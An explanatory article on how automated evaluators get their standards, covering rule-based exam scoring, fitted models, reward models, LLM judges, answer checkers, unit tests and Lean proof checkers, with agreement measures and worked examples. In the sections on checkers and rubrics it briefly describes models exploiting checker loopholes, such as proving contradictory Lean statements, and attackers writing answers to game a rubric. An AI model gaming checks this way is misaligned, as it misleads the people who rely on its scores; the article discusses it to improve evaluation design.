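# How automated evaluators get their standards: explicit rules, fitted models and human ratings

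## What an automated evaluator is and how its agreement with people is measured

An automated evaluator is a program or model that assigns a score, grade or preference to a piece of work without a person judging that piece. Testing organisations use automated evaluators to mark essays and spoken answers, machine translation researchers use them to compare translation systems, and companies that build chatbots use them to train and test new models. In all of these fields the evaluator's standard has to come from people, but it can do so in quite different ways.

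A customer might ask a chatbot how to reset a home router and get a 70-word reply with four correct numbered steps but no warning that a factory reset wipes the Wi-Fi password.

A written rule could determine the score. Suppose a company's support team requires replies to stay under 100 words and to warn the customer before any step that deletes settings. Each requirement is a criterion, a statement of one thing good work must do or avoid, and is checked separately. A program counts the words and searches the text for a warning. A reply that is short enough but has no warning fails.

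A decision tree, a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in a grade or a probability, could score the same reply using past grades. Suppose staff graded 500 old replies, and a fitting procedure searched for the questions that best separated the passes from the fails. The resulting tree checks whether a reply has numbered steps and whether it is longer than 50 words. The router reply meets both conditions. Staff passed 80% of the old replies that also met both, so the tree gives the router reply a 0.8 probability of passing. Numbered steps and length are features, or measured properties of the work. The missing warning doesn't affect the result because nobody measured warnings.

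The company could instead use a reward model, which gives each reply a score meant to predict which one people would prefer. Its developers trained it on, say, 100,000 pairs of replies, each marked with the one a person picked. Suppose it gives the router reply 1.7 and a longer reply 1.2. Neither score means much alone, but the difference predicts that people would pick the shorter reply. It is hard to tell from outside the model whether the missing warning lowered the router reply's score.

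These evaluators differ in when human judgement enters. With written rules, people make their judgements before any scoring starts and state them as policy. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, describe licensing tests for architects and doctors that essentially work this way. Experts define what the program measures and how to combine the parts, and nobody tunes the program to match human scores. One committee may write the rules while another checks both the rules and the scores they produce.

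To make a small fitted model, people judge examples, and a statistical procedure finds the questions or weights that reproduce their judgements. This method is called policy capturing when the aim is to reproduce experts' ratings without asking the experts to explain them. A large model trained on ratings also learns from judged examples, but usually from many more, and it stores what it learns in parameters that nobody can read as a policy. Rules, assessments and ratings are all training signals, the information from which an evaluator gets its standard.

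Evaluators often mix these sources. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) built a scorer for the fluency of people speaking English as a second language. It combines a plain average of five measured features, such as the share of time spent silent, with a fluency score from a large language model that reads the transcript. For the average, Uehara set the direction of each feature in advance from earlier research (more silence, less fluency) and fitted nothing to human ratings. An LLM judge, meaning a large language model prompted or trained to assess work, also mixes sources to some degree when it uses a rubric, a list of criteria with points or levels attached. The rubric is stated policy, but the model's interpretation of terms such as "clear" or "well organised" comes from its training.

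### What "human standard" can mean

Developers usually test an evaluator on a gold set, which is held-out work labelled by trusted raters. They then report how well the evaluator agrees with "human judgement", which can mean the judgement of one rater, the consensus of a panel, the stated policy of an expert body or the preferences of users.

The differences between human standards are large in practice. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge on written solutions to German law problems and included several human standards. The pass mark, 4 points on a scale from 0 to 18, is official policy set by a federal ordinance. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it, and their average served as the panel's view. The person who wrote each problem also graded the solutions, as a single expert who knew the intended answer. An evaluator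 could agree with one of these standards but not another. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on the same 18-point scale.

Bennett and colleagues prefer the average of several experts' grades, given under good conditions, to a single rating from a hurried marker, because the average is more reliable and arguably more valid. User preferences differ from expert grades because a customer who picks the friendlier of two replies about a router has applied no rubric and may not have checked that the steps work. Those preferences are the right standard for a company that wants to know what customers like, but a poor one for judging whether the steps are correct.

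### The measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which the evaluator and the human gave the same label. On a scale with several points, researchers often also report the share of scores that fall within one point of each other, which can be much higher. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models' grammar and translation, three LLM judges gave exactly the same score 59% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Percentage agreement does not correct for chance agreement. If the evaluator and the human both pass nearly every answer, they will agree on most of them even if neither can recognise a bad one.

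Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Take 100 answers that a human and a machine have each passed or failed:

| | Machine: pass | Machine: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: pass | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Human: fail | 15 | 30 | 45 |
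| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 answers, so Pₒ is 0.70. Each side passes 55% of the answers. If each passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both would fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means the pair achieved 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

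Many papers describe kappa values as "moderate" or "substantial", using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, that the scale's thresholds are not universally accepted. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so it can be low even when raw agreement is high.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from 1 to 6, a 5 against a 6 counts as just as wrong as a 1 against a 6. Quadratically weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, charges each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss:

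κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing the two sides' scores at random. The weighting can change the result substantially. Two raters in *Beyond Training* (2026) scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They gave identical scores to five and differed by one point on two. Unweighted kappa is 0.53. With linear weights, which penalize disagreements in proportion to their size, it is 0.63, and with quadratic weights it is 0.74. Seven items is very few, and changing a single rating would have moved the quadratic figure by about 0.13. Quadratic weighting penalizes an evaluator only lightly for often being wrong by one point, which matters if one point separates a pass from a fail.

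Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The calculation divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It uses only each score's distance from that marker's average, so it isn't affected if one marker is stricter overall. An evaluator that marks every essay exactly two points below the teacher has a correlation of 1 with the teacher. Differences in how widely the two spread their scores don't affect r either.

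Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that ties correlation to quadratically weighted kappa:

κ_w ≈ r × 2·s_X·s_Y / (s_X² + s_Y² + (m_X − m_Y)²)

Here m stands for each side's mean score. Suppose r is 0.80, both sides have a standard deviation of one point, and the evaluator is one point stricter on average. The fraction is then 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or two thirds, and kappa drops to about 0.53. When the means and spreads match, the fraction is 1 and kappa nearly equals r. Correlation also depends on the range of quality in the sample. If all the essays are about equally good, the two sides' scores have little variation in common, so r is low even when the scores are close, as *M-GATE* found within narrow bands of scores.

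Two further measures look only at order. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, replaces each score by its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau works on pairs. It takes every possible pair of items, counts those that both sides put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs.

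Suppose a human ranks four translations A, B, C, D and an evaluator ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's ρ for the same rankings is 0.80, so comparing a tau from one paper with a ρ from another shows nothing about the evaluators. Both measures ignore how far apart the items' scores are and the overall level of the scores, so an evaluator that fails every translation but ranks them in the right order still gets 1. Versions of tau also differ in how they treat ties, which matters for LLM judges because they produce many ties when they score in coarse steps.

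An evaluator's agreement with people can be measured in several ways. Nagl and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between their LLM judge and the reviewers' average score, a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail, and an average error of 10.8 points out of 100. The correlation is useful for ranking solutions, and the kappa for deciding which students pass. None of these measures can establish that the raters were judging the right thing. James separates reliability, which is consistency between raters, from validity, which is whether the ratings capture the quality they are supposed to capture.

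### The human ceiling

An agreement of 0.70 might be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree with one another on the same work. Researchers use this agreement between people, called the human ceiling, as the benchmark for an evaluator. It can be quite low. Rudner and Gagne (2001), in *An Overview of Three Approaches to Scoring Written Essays by Computer*, put the typical correlation between human ratings in American state tests at 0.70 to 0.75 and called matching it "not a very high, nor very meaningful, standard".

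"Ceiling" is also a misleading word, because an evaluator can exceed it, by an amount that Uto derives. Suppose each rating is a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that a very large pool of raters would give. If true scores have a variance of 3 across essays and one rater's errors have a variance of 1, the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of variance that comes from true scores, is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. That is also the expected correlation between two such raters. Averaging two raters halves the error variance, so the reliability of their average is 3 / 3.5, about 0.86. A perfect evaluator, one that always outputs the true score, would correlate with that average at the square root of the average's reliability, about 0.93. An evaluator with as much error as one human rater would reach √(0.75 × 0.86), about 0.80.

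So we should expect an evaluator no better than a single human rater to agree with the average human rating more (0.80) than two humans agree with each other (0.75). This is simply because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

Real essays show the same pattern. Uto computed the three figures as quadratically weighted kappas for two public collections in which two people had scored each essay, and fitted a standard neural model to both:

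| Essays | Two humans with each other | Evaluator with one human's error | Perfect evaluator | Neural model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP (school essays) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| ELLIPSE (English learners) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

On ELLIPSE, the neural model passed the usual benchmark, agreement between two humans, but still fell short of what one human rater would achieve on the same test. The derivation assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, averaging does not remove it, and the true limit may be lower than the calculated one.

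The gap widens with more raters. Uehara used speeches that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.39 on average, and one rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62. The automated scorer's correlation with the consensus was 0.82, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters.

The choice of human standard can matter more than the choice of evaluator. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored the same 168 images. The average quadratically weighted kappa between the people was 0.53. The same judge had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 against each person and 0.73 against the majority of the four.

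### From Project Essay Grade to LLM judges

Researchers have compared automated evaluators with human raters since the field began. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. Clerks typed school essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each essay, including its length, its commas and the length of its words. Page called these measures "proxes" because they stood in for qualities the computer could not measure. The modern term is "proxy", meaning a feature that goes along with quality without being part of it. A weighted sum of the 30 measures, fitted to teachers' ratings of 272 essays, correlated with those ratings at 0.71.

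*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a 1967 conference paper by Page, includes a table headed "Which One is the Computer?" It gives the correlations between five judges of 138 essays, four teachers and a computer program, without identifying which is the program. The essays were new to the program. All the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page called the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. They were, but in good part because the teachers agreed so little with one another.

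Computing was expensive, and the idea had little commercial use until the 1990s. In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Peter Foltz introduced the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which scored an essay by how similar its vocabulary was to that of essays people had already graded. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, developed e-rater, which combined measures of content and sentence structure. By 2001 e-rater was scoring essays for the GMAT, a business-school admission test. In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks that learn their own features from graded essays. Large language models then made it possible to score work from instructions, with few or no graded examples.

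LLM judges are now used well beyond schools. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of their use in medicine, found ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa between an LLM judge and human experts. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

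## Rules that a program can check

A rule-based evaluator follows if/then statements about things a program can count, measure or compare, so it doesn't have to interpret its instructions as an LLM judge does. For example, if a support reply has more than 100 words, then it fails. Most of the effort goes into choosing the rules, which is usually much harder than checking them.

One of the best-known examples is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to get a licence in the United States. Its last stage, Step 3, includes 13 or 14 simulated patients, and the examinee has up to 10 or 20 minutes for each (USMLE, 2026). Each case opens with a short history. The examinee then types orders for tests and treatments, without a list of suggestions, and moves a simulated clock forward to see the results. The software recognises nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300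 tests and treatments, according to Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2016) in Drasgow's *Technology and Testing*. The exam first used a formula fitted to doctors' ratings for scoring, and later switched to rules.

### Turning expert policy into rules

The developers first have to decide which observable actions the rules will cover. The program logs every order and its simulated time, but has no record of how the examinee would talk to a patient. *Computer-based Case Simulations*, USMLE's guide for examinees, excludes skills that require human interaction from what the cases measure. The program could check whether the patient recovered, but that would be a poor measure of the doctor because, as USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions* tells examinees, a patient may get worse despite ideal care or better with none. The rules therefore cover what the examinee did and when.

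Next, expert doctors state their policy for each case. One of USMLE's sample cases is a 65-year-old man with a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and presses on the heart. The examinee should examine the chest, let the air out with a needle immediately, insert a chest tube and then order an x-ray to check that the lung has re-expanded. Ordering the x-ray before the patient is stable lowers the score because it delays treatment, and so does failing to order one after the tube is in. Ordering painkillers or a blood count doesn't affect the score. Because the same x-ray can be good or bad depending on when it's ordered, the doctors have to specify its place in the sequence rather than just list it as one or the other.

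Programmers then write the policy as conditions on the log. Clauser and colleagues give this example:

if "ordered chest x-ray before hour 4" = 0 then score ≤ 3

The 0 means the examinee did not order the x-ray in time. The rule then caps the score at 3, whatever else the examinee did.

An invented case shows how such a rule works alongside others. A woman has a fever and a cough, and she probably has pneumonia. Scores run from 1 to 9, and every examinee starts at 9. The committee adds three rules of its own to the x-ray rule. One examinee starts an antibiotic at hour 1, orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria) at hour 2 and orders the chest x-ray at hour 5.

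| Rule | What the examinee did | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chest x-ray before hour 4: score at most 3 | X-ray at hour 5 | Cap of 3 |
| No antibiotic before hour 8: score at most 5 | Antibiotic at hour 1 | None |
| Antibiotic before blood culture: subtract 1 | Antibiotic first | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Unnecessary invasive procedure: subtract 2 | No such procedure | None |

The program subtracts first, which gives 8, and then applies the cap, which gives 3. If the examinee had ordered the x-ray at hour 3, the score would have been 8.

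The developers now compare the program's scores with experts' scores. Suppose three doctors read the same log and give it 5, 6 and 6. They explain that a late x-ray is dangerous mainly when the patient is still untreated, and this patient had been on an antibiotic since hour 1. Nobody on the committee had thought of that combination, so its policy didn't cover it. The committee now rewrites the rule so that the cap of 3 applies only if the examinee ordered neither an x-ray nor an antibiotic before hour 4, and a late x-ray alone caps the score at 6. The examinee's score rises to 6.

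The committee should then test the new rule on logs it hasn't seen, because a rule changed to fit one examinee may misscore others. Some gaps don't require a change to the rule. If the doctors had overlooked the time of the x-ray, the original rule would have been right and their ratings wrong.

Julian (1990), in *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, describes another check, from the exam's early trials with medical students. A committee looked for items in the scoring key that didn't fit the rest or were unexpectedly difficult. Often the item was badly defined. One item required students to order two actions in sequence, but the high scorers ordered both at once. The committee also considered adding actions that nobody had anticipated to the key, usually as risks to avoid. This method doesn't need experts to rate whole performances, but it can only find rules that clash with the rest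 of the key, so it would miss the problem if the whole key rewarded the wrong thing.

### Where the subject is mechanical

Doctors have to agree that four hours is too long to wait for an x-ray, but a rule about drainage needs much less agreement because water runs downhill. The Architect Registration Examination, an American licensing test, has included tasks such as altering a site so that rain drains away from a building. A program can read the ground heights from the candidate's drawing and check that they never rise with distance from the building. Heights of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.5 metres would pass, while 10.0, 9.8 and 9.9 would fail because the ground rises again. A program can also simulate a rainstorm on the finished design and check where the water goes.

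Expert judgement still matters when the program combines these checks, because physics doesn't determine how to weight them. The program groups features into clusters, grades each cluster as acceptable, intermediate or unacceptable, and uses weights that let success on a critical feature outweigh minor mistakes. *'Mental model' comparison of automated and human scoring* (Williamson et al., 1999) compared the program's scores with those of human graders for 3,613 candidate solutions and found high correspondence.

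Packet Tracer, a program from the networking company Cisco, lets students build and configure simulated computer networks. To set a test, an instructor builds a correct version, called the answer network, and chooses which of its settings the program will compare with the student's. The instructor might include the choice of router, for instance, but not a computer's exact address. Because a student may build a working network with different settings, Packet Tracer also offers connectivity tests, described on its help page, *Answer Network*. When the student asks for the results, the program sends data across the student's network and grades whether the network works.

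The American exam for accountants has scoring rules that avoid penalising valid work. Clauser and colleagues explain that these rules can accept any figure within a set tolerance. The rules can also calculate the expected value of one spreadsheet cell from what the candidate entered in another, so that one mistake isn't penalised twice.

Developing all this for each task takes a lot of work. Bennett and colleagues note that such tasks came into use early in licensing exams, in the 1990s, partly because those exams could be longer and their costs could be passed on to candidates.

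### Three conditions, tried on a persuasive essay

Clauser and colleagues set three conditions for scoring by rules. It must be feasible to quantify every factor in the judgement, experts must be able to state their rules, and expert opinion must be credible as the gold standard. The drainage task meets all three fairly easily, but each is difficult to meet for a persuasive essay, their example of a hard case.

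Suppose a student argues that a town should build a cycle lane and writes, "Accidents in the next town fell by 40% after it built one." A program can detect the percentage, the word "after" and the length of the sentence. It would find much the same features in "Accidents in the next town fell by 40% after it closed the main road", which is no evidence for cycle lanes. The essay's persuasiveness depends on whether the evidence supports the claim, which these features don't measure. A language model can often identify which sentence supports the claim, but then the score depends on the model's output rather than a rule that a program can check.

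The second condition is hard to meet even where teachers agree on general principles. A teacher can easily say that an essay should answer the strongest objection, but a rule would also have to specify how many points to deduct for a half-answered objection and whether unusually good evidence makes up for it. Teachers probably settle such questions essay by essay. Doctors also find it difficult to state their rules, and need a skilled facilitator to help them. Later rules matched doctors' ratings more closely than earlier ones did, and Clauser and colleagues suspect the reason is better methods of drawing out the doctors' policies.

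Expert rankings would be an imperfect gold standard for essays. Experts would probably agree on which essays are excellent and which are poor, but they would rank the ones in between differently. Persuasive writing can also be judged by whether it changes readers' minds, and an essay could impress a panel of teachers without convincing any of its readers. Experts disagree in medicine too. When separate panels of doctors wrote rules for scoring the same cases, the resulting scores correlated only moderately.

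Rules can still cover parts of an essay. A program can enforce a word limit or check that the student cited two sources, but it can't use such rules to score persuasiveness except through proxies.

### Checkers for language models

Developers of language models now use rules on a much larger scale, mainly for mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The program may match answers against a key, run unit tests on code or check a formal proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Developers use the same kinds of program to score models on benchmarks.

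All of these checkers sometimes reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies of these checkers. Researchers usually report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted.

#### Answer matching

An answer-matching program extracts the final answer from the model's text, standardizes the notation and tests whether it equals the reference answer. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one in an unfamiliar form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86%, meaning the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. Recall fell to 78% on one difficult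 set of problems and was below 60% on general science questions. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.93.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers the checkers are more likely to misjudge. This is worrying because models have improved a great deal since that test.

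Some published error rates look worse because they are shares of the rejected answers, not of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. If a model gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and the checker accepts 86% of the correct answers (its recall) and none of the wrong ones, it rejects 300 wrong answers and 98 correct ones. Those 98 are 14% of the correct answers but about 25% of the 398 rejections.

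*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures wrong rejections without human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

*TinyV* (2025) instead attributes wrong rejections mainly to ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference. The two diagnoses can both be right, because *TinyV* examined answers that models wrote, while Xin generated the variants by program, and models don't produce all those variants equally often. Xin's percentages show which forms a checker can't handle, but not how many answers it gets wrong in normal use.

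#### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code and checks the result, much as Packet Tracer's connectivity tests do for a network. The best-studied example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which succeeds if the changed code passes the project's own tests.

Tests can accept wrong patches because they only try some of the possible inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a function called PolyFit that had to handle missing data. An incorrect patch passed because the test covered only the case where both x and y values were missing. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Among the patches that had passed those weak tests, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of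 the benchmark, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in SWE-bench Verified, a version that software engineers had screened. These rates apply only to tasks where the extra tests exposed a gap, so they aren't error rates for the whole benchmark.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the project's tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a wrong one may pass too. However, some correct patches fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description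 didn't mention, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so 59.4% is surely higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, the 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some of the tests were too strict and others too lax. Engineers picked low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a checker errs by being too strict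 or too lax depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is an answer matcher or a test suite. The SWE-bench results support this. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject correct fixes that work differently and still pass some incorrect ones.

#### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies every step, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample. Many problems appear in several versions and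 many findings are only warnings, so 4,833 out of 10,000 is not an error rate.

Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, so a formula with a subtraction may not mean what it would on paper. Other faults are mistakes in translation. An early version of one problem had assumptions that contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics. Faults can also make a problem impossible to prove, so even a good prover loses points. Models in training can learn to exploit loopholes in any of these checkers.

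*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three easily confused questions: whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works correctly, and whether the statement expresses the intended claim. A trivially true step inside a proof is harmless, because the theorem still follows. But if the statement to be proved is itself trivially true, a benchmark gives credit for a valid proof that shows nothing of substance.

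### The same score every time

Rules let people find out why a piece of work got its score. A doctor who disagrees with a 3 for a late x-ray can identify the rule responsible and dispute it. Rules also give identical scores to identical work, which human markers often fail to do. This consistency holds only within one version of the program. Xin found that two configurations of the same answer checker disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, so two published accuracy figures may not be comparable unless the researchers used the same settings.

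The drawback of this consistency, as Clauser and colleagues point out, is that a programming error repeats for every examinee. Averaging reduces the separate errors of human markers, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake whenever its conditions arise, so scoring more work doesn't reduce the error.

One of Xin's four checkers had a fault of this kind. If the text of an answer didn't match the reference exactly, the checker compared the two as numbers and accepted any difference of up to 0.01%:

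|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 is reasonable for rounded decimals, but it also accepts a whole number that is wrong by 1 whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all the rest. Overall, it wrongly accepted 16%, which could easily be mistaken for random error. Because the rule is readable, the fault is simple to explain and to fix by requiring whole numbers to match exactly.

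## Written criteria applied by a language model

An LLM judge can apply requirements that a program can't check by counting, such as a support team's requirement that replies be easy to follow. Written rules can therefore cover essays, medical advice and conversation, but the score also depends on how the model interprets the rules.

### From a policy to a score

Suppose the team's policy says that replies should solve the customer's problem, be easy to follow and not make customers lose their settings unnecessarily. The developers split this policy into criteria and write each one as a yes-or-no question. Experts, here the senior support staff, decide how many points a yes is worth, with negative points for faults. The language model receives the customer's message, the reply and a question, and outputs a yes or a no, usually with a short reason. Ordinary code then adds up the points.

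The router reply from earlier, with its correct steps and missing warning, might score as follows:

| Question | Points for a yes | Judge's answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the steps correct and in the right order? | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Does the reply warn the customer before any step that deletes settings? | 4 | No | 0 |
| Could a customer with no technical knowledge follow the reply? | 3 | Yes | 3 |
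| Does the reply recommend a factory reset without first suggesting a restart? | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The total is 4 points out of a possible 12. As a formula, with w for the points and y for the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no):

score = Σ wⱼ × yⱼ

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula for health advice, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10. A language model sets the weights according to tiers of clinical severity, so the points in a rubric don't always come from experts.

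The third question is the most open to interpretation. If the model classifies "hold the reset pin for ten seconds" as confusing for a beginner, the total drops from 4 to 1, even though the rubric and the reply are the same.

A rubric can also be flawed before any model applies it. A reply that clearly explains how to reset the wrong device would still earn 3 points for being easy to follow. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that a plain weighted sum treats criteria as independent even when some matter only if others are met. The team could fix this here by awarding the 3 points only when the steps are correct. The survey also points out that listing criteria lets a judge ignore everything else, so a rude reply would lose no points under this rubric.

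*PReMISE* (2026) proposes several tests of a rubric. One checks whether the scores stay the same when someone rewords the criteria or reruns the judge. Another checks whether the rubric helps a judge predict people's preferences. In a third, an attacker who has seen the rubric writes answers designed to exploit it, and a separate checker without access to the scores decides whether the high-scoring answers are good.

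### Where the written rules enter

In the router example, the prompt contains the rules every time the judge scores a reply. If the team changes its policy, it edits the prompt, and the new policy applies from the next reply.

Developers can instead use the rules to label examples and then train a separate evaluator on the labels. Anthropic did this in Constitutional AI, a method it published in December 2022. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. Anthropic then showed a model pairs of new answers and one principle picked at random from the list, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a reward model on both sets of labels and used it to train the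 chatbot.

The reward model is not given the principles when it scores an answer, so developers who want to change a principle have to relabel the examples and retrain the model. Because the principles were picked at random, nobody decided how much each should count when two conflict. The reward model learns some balance between them from the labels.

A third use is to write a new rubric for each task, since a criterion such as "Tells the user to call an ambulance" is useful for a question about chest pain but not for one about sleep. HealthBench, a test of health advice from chatbots, uses such rubrics. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), hundreds of doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its roughly 5,000 conversations. Developers also train models on such rubrics. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) classes them as "prompt-specific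 AI feedback".

Few projects can afford hundreds of doctors, so language models now write many of these rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) describes a system that infers a large pool of criteria from a task's instructions and source documents and then selects a usable subset. Ranking the criteria turns out to be harder than generating them. This is a significant weakness, because a policy consists mostly of decisions about which criteria matter. The paper also describes OpenRubrics, which derives criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so its written rules come partly from ratings. If a model writes the criteria, sets the points and answers the questions, experts influence the standard only through any checks they make on the result.

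### Making experts agree before testing the judge

A judge can't match two experts who apply the same criterion differently. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) therefore test the experts before testing the judge. They developed the method at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, and tried it on chatbots' answers about the news.

Senior experts first evaluated real chatbot answers in interviews and explained their reasoning. A small group turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards independently, and Goldfarb and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

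α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is interpreted like kappa. If alpha fell below 0.67, senior experts looked for ambiguities in the standards and revised them. Once the standards were final, the developers adjusted only the judge, then tested it on answers they had held back.

The target for the judge was an F1 above 0.70. F1 combines precision (here, how many of the judge's flags are right) with recall (how many of the items that deserve a flag get one):

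F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge's F1 score stays close to the lower of its precision and recall. A judge with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.57, although the ordinary average is 0.70. When there are several labels, researchers compute F1 for each and average the results, weighting the labels either equally or by how common they are.

| Standard | Two experts with each other (α) | Judge's F1, weighted by label frequency | Judge's F1, labels counted equally |
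| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of source (six types) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet or not | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutral answer or not | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

A target of 0.70 is not very demanding. If precision and recall are both 0.70, the judge misses three in ten biased answers, and three in ten of its flags are wrong. That may be good enough to compare two chatbots over thousands of answers, provided the errors don't favour one of them, but it's too low for decisions about single answers.

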